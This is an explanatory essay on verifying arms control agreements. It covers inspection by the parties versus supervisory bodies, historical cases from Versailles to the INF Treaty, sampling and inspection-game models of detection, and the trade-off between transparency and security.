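# Verifying arms control agreements: inspection by the parties or by a supervisory body

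## What verification is and who can carry it out

In an arms control agreement, states limit the weapons they build, hold, test or use, on the understanding that other states will do the same. Verification is how each state finds out whether the others are complying. Governments have used satellites, seismographs, cameras, written declarations and visiting inspectors to verify agreements, and for about a century they have argued over who should do the verifying.

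A government that fully intends to comply with an arms control treaty may still refuse to sign if it cannot check whether its rival is complying. Suppose two rivals agree to hold 100 missiles each. If both comply, each saves money and neither falls behind. If one secretly builds 200, the honest state is worse off than with no treaty, because it would otherwise have kept building. To use invented figures, suppose that, compared with having no treaty, the honest state gains 1 if both comply and loses 9 if its rival cheats. Signing is then worthwhile only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If verification exposes cheating early enough to cut the loss from 9 to 2, being 67 per cent sure is enough. Credible verification is therefore an incentive to join, as *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR),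 points out. It can also discourage the few states that plan to cheat or fear the intrusion from joining.

### The steps, and who performs them

An expert study published by the United Nations (1995) defines verification as a process of collecting, collating and analysing data to reach "an informed judgement" on whether a party is complying with its obligations. A 1990 UN study had defined it in relation to obligations under agreements. The 1995 definition also covers Security Council decisions and promises that a state makes on its own and wants others to check.

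Monitoring means collecting data. Verification also includes judging whether the data show a breach of the treaty. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) places that judgement at the political level. For example, a satellite can photograph an unexplained building beside a missile base, but someone has to decide whether the building breaks the treaty.

In practice something comes before the monitoring and something comes after the judgement, which makes five steps in all.

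- **Declaration.** Each state lists the weapons, sites or activities that the treaty covers. Careful wording matters here, and the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons contained 124 definitions. Ola Dahlman, a test-ban specialist writing in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010), separates two questions about any declaration. Whether it is correct is fairly easy to check, by going to the site and looking. Whether it is complete is much harder, since the missing items could be anywhere.
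- **Monitoring.** SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book by Allan Krass for the Stockholm peace research institute, divides this into surveillance, such as a tamper-proof camera that watches a nuclear plant around the clock, and reconnaissance, such as a satellite photograph that somebody orders because a particular place has attracted attention.
- **Analysis.** Specialists turn raw signals into a picture of events. A missile's exhaust plume on an infrared sensor becomes a speed and an altitude; a seismologist reads a tremor as an earthquake or an explosion. Some ambiguity usually survives, and extra data can add to it if the new data conflict with the old.
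- **Judgement.** Somebody decides whether the event was a violation.
- **Response.** The other parties ask for an explanation or a correction, and if that fails they act.

The treaty determines who carries out each of these tasks. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2010) describes the American and Russian practice, in which each government does nearly everything for itself. *Verification of Disarmament Treaties* (Bothe, 2007) sets out the procedure under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has its own organisation with a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat.

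| Step | US–Russian missile treaties | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Each party sends data to the other | Each party declares sites that handle specified chemicals in specified quantities |
| Monitoring | Each party's satellites and radars and, since the late 1980s, its inspectors | The Secretariat's inspectors; states may also use their own means |
| Analysis | Each party's intelligence agencies | The Secretariat |
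| Judgement | Each party's political leaders | The Secretariat reports doubts to an Executive Council of member states |
| Response | Talks, then changes in a party's own forces or withdrawal | The Council asks for a remedy; the conference of all parties can suspend rights or turn to the UN Security Council |

The arrangement in the right-hand column is less like a court than it appears. Bothe notes that the Convention does not give the Council formal power to make a binding ruling on whether a state has complied. Dahlman holds that states remain ultimately responsible for verifying one another even when an organisation carries out the inspections. An organisation can therefore do the monitoring and most of the analysis, but much of the judgement is left to governments.

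### What checking is for

Verification should deter cheating, give warning in time when deterrence fails, and let honest states prove that they are honest.

Verification can deter cheating even when detection is imperfect. A government considering cheating cannot know whether or when the other parties will notice, and each additional source of information makes this harder to predict. Woolf adds that concealment is a burden, because the government has to build or alter facilities to hide the work and may come to doubt the military value of weapons kept this way. Dahlman quotes a related point from General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the nuclear test ban treaty for the US president. Shalikashvili argued that deterrence extends to some explosions smaller than those monitors are confident of detecting, because an evader cannot be confident that these will go undetected.

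It is less clear how much verification has deterred violations. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) claims that the lack of effective provisions has historically encouraged violations. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (2006), Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, finds few violations of the US–Soviet agreements of the Cold War but thinks the nuclear arsenals did far more than verification to deter them. A good record of compliance cannot settle the question, because it would look the same whether verification or the arsenals had deterred violations. Verification also cannot deter a government that does not mind being caught.

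That last case is why timing matters. Finding a violation years afterwards has some use, but the other parties need to learn of it while they can still respond, ideally while the violator is still preparing.

The third purpose is to let an honest state show that it is complying. If it comes under suspicion, denials do little to clear it, since a cheating state would issue the same ones. Opening its bases to regular, agreed inspections provides better evidence. Woolf reports that many analysts considered this the most valuable part of the first START treaty, whose fifteen years of inspections and data exchanges gave each side a better understanding of the other's forces. Inspections can also mislead, because a state that has hidden a violation well can cite its inspection record as evidence of compliance.

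### How much checking is enough

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so governments need a standard short of certainty. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring these lesser violations was politically harmful. It therefore asked for "effective" verification, which was meant to detect them too.

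The best-known statement of the new standard is narrower than that. It comes from Paul Nitze, who had led the US delegation at the start of the talks on the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Verification can meet this standard while missing violations that don't matter militarily, but it must detect the others early enough for the United States to respond before the violator benefits. Woolf judges that the "adequate" and "effective" standards turned out to be much the same once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

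Nitze applied the idea to the question of whether the Soviet Union could hide some of the banned missiles. In a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that it could. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to grant Soviet inspectors that right on American territory. But he argued that hidden missiles would not amount to a significant capability without flight tests, trained crews and working bases, all of which the United States could detect.

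Belcher (1988) reported in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* that Senator Jesse Helms was not persuaded, citing classified estimates that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 missiles beyond the 650 it had declared. Nitze replied that intelligence estimates varied and that the Soviet figures generally fell within their range. That disagreement would have defeated the treaty if the standard were certainty. It mattered less under Nitze's standard because he expected any hidden missiles to become steadily less reliable without tests. His argument is weakest for the first few years, when missiles that had already passed their tests would presumably still work, and it does not apply to weapons that need no visible testing or basing.

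The threshold for military significance also depends on whether the parties are enemies or friends, and on what they have limited. A total ban is usually easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile proves a violation and there are no permitted ones to count. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argues that a future agreement that included China and small, mobile nuclear weapons would need a stricter standard than the US–Russian treaty of 2010 did.

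### Who may check

An arms control agreement can also have no verifier. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on American and Russian nuclear warheads had no verification provisions of its own. The US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading it, since it only recorded reductions that both had already announced. But Michael Krepon observes that the treaty relied on the provisions of the older START treaty, which were still in force.

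A state can also report on itself. The United States, Britain and France have each declared the size of their nuclear stockpiles, and no one has verified the figures. Self-reporting is a little stronger when two states report the same event. The UN asks governments to report both their arms exports and their imports to its Register of Conventional Arms, which began operating in the early 1990s. The register has no inspectors, but a reader can compare the seller's figure with the buyer's.

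When the parties carry out inspections themselves, each state examines the others and draws its own conclusions. It may use national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors) or send its own officers to inspect in person. The inspecting state is often the inspected state's main adversary, so it has strong reason to be thorough, but also some reason to look at things the treaty does not cover.

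A supervisory body is an international organisation with its own staff and a treaty right to collect information or inspect. These bodies range from the International Atomic Energy Agency down to the tiny secretariat of the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, which is mainly a clearing-house for information. They give small states access to data and techniques that they could not afford alone. Chayes warns that relying on such a body also raises doubts about its objectivity and competence, which can create new distrust. States with good satellites tend to keep using them even when a supervisory body exists, so the parties and the body often both carry out checks.

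Non-governmental organisations also check compliance. Landmine Monitor, a network of campaign groups, gathers facts on compliance with the landmine ban in countries inside and outside the treaty. Such groups can publish at once and need no diplomatic permission, but their judgements carry less weight than their facts. In 2006 the London research centre VERTIC consulted a dozen non-governmental organisations. Its director, Andreas Persbo, reports in the same UNIDIR volume as Dahlman that only half thought they could usefully assess compliance, and few would fully trust one another's assessments. Persbo attributes this more to motive than to competence, because a group that campaigns for a ban can be accused of having already made up its mind.

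The word "self-verification" has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean that each party verifies the others' compliance itself, without an outside body, which Chayes calls "party verification". It can also mean that a state vouches for its own compliance. The first is more clearly called "inspection by the parties" and the second "self-reporting".

### From Versailles to the first inspectors on Soviet soil

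After the First World War the victors imposed inspection on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 cut the German army to 100,000 men, and Allied control commissions worked in Germany until 1927 to enforce the disarmament clauses. Germany had no right to inspect anyone in return, and its army secretly evaded the limits, partly by training in the Soviet Union. After 1945 inspection needed the consent of undefeated powers, who disagreed at once about whether controls or disarmament should come first. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with the United States giving up national control in stages as the authority took over. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that the weapons should be banned first and the controls worked out afterwards. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's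 book, sums up the positions that then hardened. The United States considered promises without control empty, while the Soviet Union saw inspection without disarmament as espionage. The Soviet view had some basis, because when President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, the US Strategic Air Command was short of the targeting data that such flights would have supplied.

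The dispute over inspectors lasted another thirty years. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions partly because the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow; the United States wanted seven. American insistence on inspection was sometimes insincere. According to the chief US negotiator in the arms talks of around 1970, President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning multiple-warhead missiles, a condition with little chance of acceptance. The agreements of the 1970s relied instead on satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev changed the Soviet position and went further towards inspection on demand than the United States was ready to go. An agreement reached in Stockholm that year allowed on-site inspection of military activities in Europe. The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first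 US treaty to let American inspectors onto Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors onto American soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

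## How inspection deters cheating: samples, odds of detection and warning time

A treaty may cover thousands of items but allow only a few dozen visits a year, so inspectors check a sample. A state considering cheating has to weigh the odds that the sample will expose it. For items the state has declared, those odds can be calculated.

### Checking a sample

Suppose that a state has declared N sealed containers and that d of them are false, because the state has emptied them or swapped in dummies. The inspectors open n containers at random, and they miss the violation only if every one of the n is genuine. Any given false container escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the next one escapes with the slightly lower probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the d terms together gives the exact chance of missing all of them, which Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection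 Games over Time*, use to plan checks on stores of nuclear fuel. When d is small compared with N the terms are almost equal, so the chance of a complete miss, β, is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Solving for n gives the number of checks:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 5 of 100 containers are false and the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all five, they must open about 37. This is because the fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.63, so they can leave about 63 unopened. The exact calculation also gives 37. In 1979, the US intelligence community used "high confidence" for a range that started at a 90 per cent chance of detection, according to O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991).

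Inspectors need to open 90 containers if only one is false, 21 if ten are false, and 11 if twenty are false. Large violations therefore take fewer checks to catch than small ones. Violations big enough to be militarily significant tend to involve many items, so a modest sample will usually include at least one of those items. Catching smaller violations too, as the Reagan administration wanted, pushes the number of checks towards the whole stock.

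The size of the stock makes little difference to the number of checks needed if the same share of containers is false. If 5 per cent of 1,000 containers are false, inspectors need about 45 checks, hardly more than for 5 per cent of 100. But if only five of the 1,000 are false, they need about 369.

The formula assumes that the host cannot predict or steer the choice of containers, and that an inspector who opens a false one will recognise it. Even if both assumptions hold, the chance of detection can be low. Avenhaus and Krieger describe European stores, next to nuclear power stations, that hold 80 to 190 sealed casks of spent fuel. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, and a single element contains about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount that inspectors treat as enough for a bomb. One broken seal is therefore a serious violation, so d is 1. Checking a seal takes about five minutes, and a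 one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for checking, enough for 24 to 36 seals. In a store of 100 casks, that gives a 24 to 36 per cent chance of finding the broken one.

### What odds are enough to deter

A chance of detection of about 30 per cent sounds poor, but it may still deter a state that has a lot to lose. Let g be what the state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, l what it loses if the inspectors catch it, and p the probability that they do. Both g and l are measured against complying, which counts as zero. On average, cheating brings the state (1 − p)g − pl. This is negative, and the state does better to comply, when

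p > g/(g + l)

The weaker the penalties for cheating, the more thorough inspection must be to deter it. Suppose the diverted fuel is worth 10 to the state, and the state would lose 30 if detected. Then p must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent. In a store of 100 casks, inspectors must check more than 25 seals, which they can do in a day's visit. If the other parties would do little more than protest, and the state would lose only 1, the threshold rises to 10/11 and inspectors must check 91 seals. If the state would only have to put the fuel back, l is zero and only certain detection will deter it.

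False alarms raise the threshold further, because they reduce the value of being honest. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include the harm f to an innocent state when inspectors wrongly accuse it, which happens with probability α. The condition becomes p > (g + fα)/(g + l). With f = 10 and α = 10 per cent, the threshold in the first example rises from 25 to 27.5 per cent. This increase is small, but it grows with the rate of false alarms and the harm each one does.

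Nobody can measure the g and l in the inequality, and Avenhaus and Krieger accept that analysts can often estimate such values only very roughly or not at all. The values also differ from state to state, so no single detection probability is right for every member of a treaty. When administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to set one, the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". The inequality is still useful for comparisons because it shows how much extra inspection a stiffer penalty can replace.

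Deterrence also depends on how likely a state believes detection to be, which may differ from the true probability. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that the two will be close, because experts scrutinise important verification systems so heavily that any weakness will be apparent. If so, poor monitoring gives a state less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat first, since it expects its rivals to reason the same way.

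### Why surprise matters

The inspected state can watch the inspectors come and go and time its violation accordingly, so p is not always the fixed number assumed so far. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) modeled this as a game. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods or events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The inspected state decides whether and when to cheat.

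The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. With Dresher's payoffs, the state gains 1 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. The table shows the state's payoffs.

| | State cheats in period 1 | State waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1: the inspector catches it | +1: no visits remain, so it cheats safely in period 2 |
| Inspector saves the visit | +1: it gets away with it | 0: a visit in period 2 is certain, so it complies |

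If the state knows when the visit will come, it can cheat in the other period and gain 1, so the inspector should choose the period at random. If the visit comes in period 1 with probability q, the state gains 1 − 2q on average by cheating at once and q by waiting. The inspector minimizes the larger of these gains by making them equal, at q = 1/3. The state can then expect to gain 1/3 either way. Similar reasoning leads the state to cheat in period 1 one time in three. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

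The inspector should visit early only a third of the time, rather than half, because the possibility of a visit deters cheating, and once the visit has been made the state can cheat without fear of another.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and inspections and for any penalty. Applied to a year of twelve months, with the penalty still equal to the gain, the solution gives a would-be cheat an expected gain of 0.85 if the inspector has one visit, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. A heavier penalty helps as well. In the two-period game, a penalty eight times the gain cuts the state's expected gain from 1/3 to 1/10.

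Even so, in the equilibrium of the two-period game with equal stakes, the state cheats in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches it in only one of the five. The inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in period 1 and binding itself to them, without revealing the date. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this inspector leadership in their survey *Inspection Games*. At q = 1/3 the state is indifferent between cheating at once and waiting. If the inspector commits to odds slightly above 1/3, the state does better to wait, and it then cheats only if the inspector has already used the visit in period 1, which happens in just over a third of cases. The commitment must be binding because an inspector who is sure that the state will comply in period 1 is tempted to save the visit, and if the state suspects this, the announcement loses its effect.

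Surprise is less valuable when the aim is to detect a violation sooner, not just to detect it. Suppose a plant takes full stock at the end of each year, which will reveal any theft, and inspectors can make one extra visit. If they come at mid-year, on a date everybody knows, a thief who starts in January or just after the visit has six months before discovery. Avenhaus and Krieger show that no random schedule does better than this when the thief can watch the inspectors and wait. If the thief has to fix a plan at the start of the year, or cannot tell when the check takes place (as with a remote camera), a random date cuts the expected delay to about 4.4 months. They weigh that saving against the difficulty of arranging unannounced visits and the burden on the plant's operators.

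An inspectorate that covers more than one state must also decide how to divide its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses this choice for two states. If each extra day of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the day before, the inspectorate should divide its days between both states according to a fixed plan. If each extra day adds more than the day before, as when inspectors need a long stay to learn anything, it should pick one state at random and spend all its days there.

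### What an alarm is worth

*Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 textbook by Avenhaus and Canty, separates two kinds of check by whether they can produce false alarms. Looking for plain differences between a declaration and the facts, for example by opening a container to see whether it is empty, produces none. Tests on measured quantities, such as weighing nuclear material or reading a seismograph, always carry some risk of raising an alarm about a state that has done nothing wrong. Inspectors can lower that risk by demanding stronger evidence before they raise an alarm, but they will then miss more real violations.

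How seriously a government should take an alarm depends on the test's error rates and on how likely it already thought cheating was. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and the test detects 80 per cent of violations but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of honest states. In 1,000 such cases, the state would be cheating in 50, and the test would raise an alarm in 40 of those. The state would be honest in the other 950, and the test would raise an alarm in 95 of those. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises suspicion from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. Of the 865 clean results, 10 would miss a violation, so a clean result lowers suspicion to about 1 per cent.

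This calculation applies Bayes' rule. The government multiplies its prior odds that the state is cheating by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is from a cheat than from an honest state. Here the ratio is 80/10, or 8, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19. A single alarm from a test like this is therefore weak grounds for an accusation, but it is a good reason to look again. A second alarm from an unrelated test of the same quality would multiply the odds by 8 again and raise the probability of cheating to about 77 per cent.

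How sure a government is of cheating after an alarm depends as much on how likely it thought cheating was beforehand as on the test. A government that already thought cheating as likely as not would be 89 per cent sure after the same alarm. O'Neill points out that two governments, or two parties in one government, can rationally disagree about the same evidence because their earlier experience of the other state differs.

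O'Neill argues that American officials in the 1980s were wrong to aim for verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible, and uses a model with invented payoffs to show why. With a poor test, which detects 30 per cent of violations and has a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, the inspected state cheats 53 per cent of the time. With a better test, which detects 76 per cent and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the state knows it is more likely to be caught and cheats only 12 per cent of the time. Yet an alarm leaves the inspecting government 63 per cent sure of a violation under the poor test and only 50 per cent sure under the better one, because cheating is now so rare that a false alarm is as likely as a real one. The better test still reduces cheating and makes clean results more reassuring. After a clean result, the government puts the chance of a violation at 3 per cent,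 compared with 50 per cent under the poor test.

The model is simple, with a single test and a state that either cheats or complies. But it is enough to show that governments should not judge a verification system by how certain they feel after an alarm, or by its detection rate alone. As O'Neill notes, an inspector who treats any evidence, however weak, as proof of guilt will never miss a violation, but the false accusations will destroy the treaty.

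### What the formulas leave out

These calculations cover only the items on a list that the inspected state drew up. If the state hides a 101st container somewhere else, inspectors can open all 100 on the list and have no chance of finding it. A state that means to cheat will choose whichever route is safer. Suppose that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 10 per cent chance at a hidden one. If deterrence requires a 25 per cent chance of detection, as in the earlier example, the state will cheat at the hidden site, and more visits to the declared sites will not deter it. Those visits do force the state to build everything in secret, which is slower and costs more.

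Baker finds that the early system for checking that states without nuclear weapons were not making them, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In each of these cases, the weapons programme came to light or the state gave it up before it had produced a weapon, but the sampling of declared material did little to bring this about.

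Detection must also come early enough to be useful. The interval between inspections, plus the time needed to analyse the results and for the other parties to respond, must be less than the time the violator needs to benefit. If a state needs twelve months to turn a violation into a usable weapon, inspections every six months are just frequent enough when analysis takes one month and a response takes four. If the state learns to do it in nine months, the same inspections come too late, even if they detect every violation. For nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that the time needed ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium, so the two materials need different inspection timetables.

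With a limited number of inspectors, more thorough visits leave less time for frequent ones. For a store of 100 casks with a full stocktaking each year, Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how many seals inspectors must check to keep the average delay before discovery to six months. One visit during the year must cover 84 seals, two visits must cover 50 each, and three must cover 46 each. The single visit requires the fewest checks, but checking the seals takes seven hours, and the cost of an overnight stay could cancel the saving. An average of six months also means that some violations will go undiscovered for much longer, which is too late if the material can be turned into a weapon within weeks.

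Finally, somebody has to choose β, the acceptable chance of a miss. With 5 false containers in 100, cutting that chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent raises the number of checks needed from 37 to about 60. The formula cannot show whether the extra certainty justifies the extra checks. In *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book subtitled *How Much Is Enough?*, Krass argues that governments cannot separate their assessment of the evidence from the political mood in which they make it.

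The 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections involved a choice of this kind, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, came from a seismologist. Instruments at the time could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Detection thresholds and false-alarm rates are measurable, which limited the argument but still left much open to dispute. For example, an evader could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated the possibility alone as reason to reject a ban, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity unnoticed and the consequences of being caught.

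Daley expects the same argument over any future limit on training large AI systems, because an opponent can always describe one more way to evade the rules. A government can respond by asking for more inspections, but each one also reveals more of what the host wants to keep secret. The Soviet Union objected to inspection for this reason from the start, and the objection can make a higher standard of verification harder to agree on than a lower one.

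## What inspectors learn besides compliance, and how access is limited

An inspector who visits a military base to count missiles also sees its guard posts, roads and other equipment. Some exposure is unavoidable, because a state has to say where its bases are to show that none of them holds a banned weapon, and this also gives an enemy a list of targets. A state may therefore have good reason to turn inspectors away even if it is complying with the treaty.

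*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that what inspectors learn can help their government in a later war or arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to enough inspectors. If it refuses, openness must harm it in some way, and Coe and Vaynman think the harm is military.

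### When no amount of inspection will do

In their model, one state may try to arm. Another state watches it and can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. In each round, an attempt to arm costs c and succeeds with probability s. If it does not succeed, the watching state detects it with probability p, which rises with the amount of inspection. A deal must meet two conditions, given here without the model's small discount for delay. The first ensures that the inspected state will not cheat in secret:

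[s + (1 − s)p]S ≥ sG − c

S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the inspected state would be with the new weapons than if the watching state caught and punished it. The left side is what the inspected state can expect to lose by cheating, since the reward ends if the watching state detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and becomes known. The right side is what the inspected state can expect to gain.

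The second condition ensures that neither state would do better by openly breaking the deal:

A(p) + B ≤ T

A(p) is what the watching state could gain by attacking or winning an arms race with the help of what it has learned. B is what the inspected state could gain by expelling the inspectors and then arming. T is the deal's total value to both states. If A(p) + B is greater than T, no division of the benefits will satisfy both.

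More inspection makes the first condition, deterring cheating, easier to meet, but makes the second, keeping the inspected state safe, harder. As an invented example, let T be 100, and suppose a conflict would leave the watching state with 70 and the inspected state with 20. New weapons would raise the inspected state's share to 80, but trying to get them costs 0.5 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If inspection revealed only compliance, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. Now suppose complete inspection would shift 5 points from the inspected state to the watching state in any conflict, and partial inspection would shift a proportionate share. The chance of detection must then be between 53 and 90 per cent, so a deal is still possible. If complete inspection would shift 10 points, the chance must be at least 56 per cent to deter cheating but no more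 than 45 per cent to keep the inspected state safe, so no deal is possible.

In the model, if inspection revealed only whether the two states were complying, they could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than if it had armed without a treaty, and the deal would save both states money.

How much an inspection reveals besides compliance depends on what else is at the site. Making plutonium or enriched uranium takes a few large plants, which may hold few other secrets. Turning the material into weapons is a smaller job that a state could do at any one of its many military bases, so a ban on that step would need inspectors at all of them. Inspectors are unnecessary if the watching state's own satellites and spies already make p, the probability of detecting a violation, high enough. The treaty then exposes nothing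 new, so the second condition no longer matters.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not provide it, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years. Inspectors would have had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at these sites. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

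Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. This goes further than their evidence. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it a reason to resist permanent inspection even if the inspectors had learned nothing about Saddam's guards.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without any inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about one. Limits on armies and air forces failed. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so governments would have needed inspectors, and Britain did not want them to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".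 Britain worried that France, as well as its enemies, would find out. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection could have worked, since British and French officials were satisfied with the Allied supervision of Germany. Those officials were probably too confident, as the German army was secretly evading its limits at the time.

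Coe and Vaynman document two pairs of Cold War negotiations in an appendix. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want such inspections in their own factories either. By 1972, satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, so SALT I limited those instead of the missiles themselves and used no inspectors.

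The talks that led to the INF Treaty began badly because satellites could easily miss the missiles' mobile launchers, and the American demand for inspections anywhere and at any time threatened secrets on both sides. The talks succeeded after negotiators devised narrower inspections. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals feared embarrassment more than espionage. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe.

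This history fits the model but shows a weakness in the test. Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off by what leaders believed about it, and Soviet beliefs changed partly because of a domestic argument about the army. Some of what they attribute to the trade-off may therefore be due to domestic politics. The failure in 1964 has another possible cause, since a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem arose where the stakes were high, but this does not show how often it was decisive.

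### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties of a technology explain why the trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the military and civilian versions look like, whether they share a development path, where states deploy them and how fast a state can convert one into the other. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

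Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Close inspection reveals more information unrelated to the treaty if the technology is also widely used. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
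| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, several in more than one period, which gives 29 cases. Five fall in the dead zone. States reached no agreement in four of these. The fifth is biological weapons, which states have banned without any system of verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect military uses of AI to fall in the dead zone too.

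Their best evidence is the history of arms control in space. In the 1960s, military and civilian satellites looked different and had few uses, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit relied on national intelligence alone. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites supported ordinary military forces as well as shipping and surveying. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States found no way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the inspections it would require could expose American secrets. Poor relations cannot fully explain these failures, because the same two governments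 signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987.

The tally of 29 cases is weaker evidence. Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and they count the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their argument, although they record no attempt to negotiate one. They also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Later the missiles moved into silos while the space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. Satellites were improving in the same years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the agreement.

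### Limiting what inspectors see

Agreements can reduce exposure by restricting where and when inspectors may go. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, inspectors could count weapons only at named ports of entry. The INF Treaty allowed inspections only for a set period.

Inspectors can also monitor a site from its perimeter. The INF Treaty let each side watch the gates of one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory had produced the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still produced the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, and opening every canister that left the factory would have revealed too much about the SS-25. American engineers therefore supplied an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, through the closed canister. The Soviet side still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres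 larger than the agreement allowed.

An inspection instrument must have limits that the host can confirm. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) calls this demonstrable control. A host can check the direction and resolution of a fixed camera. It can choose where a human inspector walks and take away the inspector's notes, but it cannot control where the inspector looks or what they remember.

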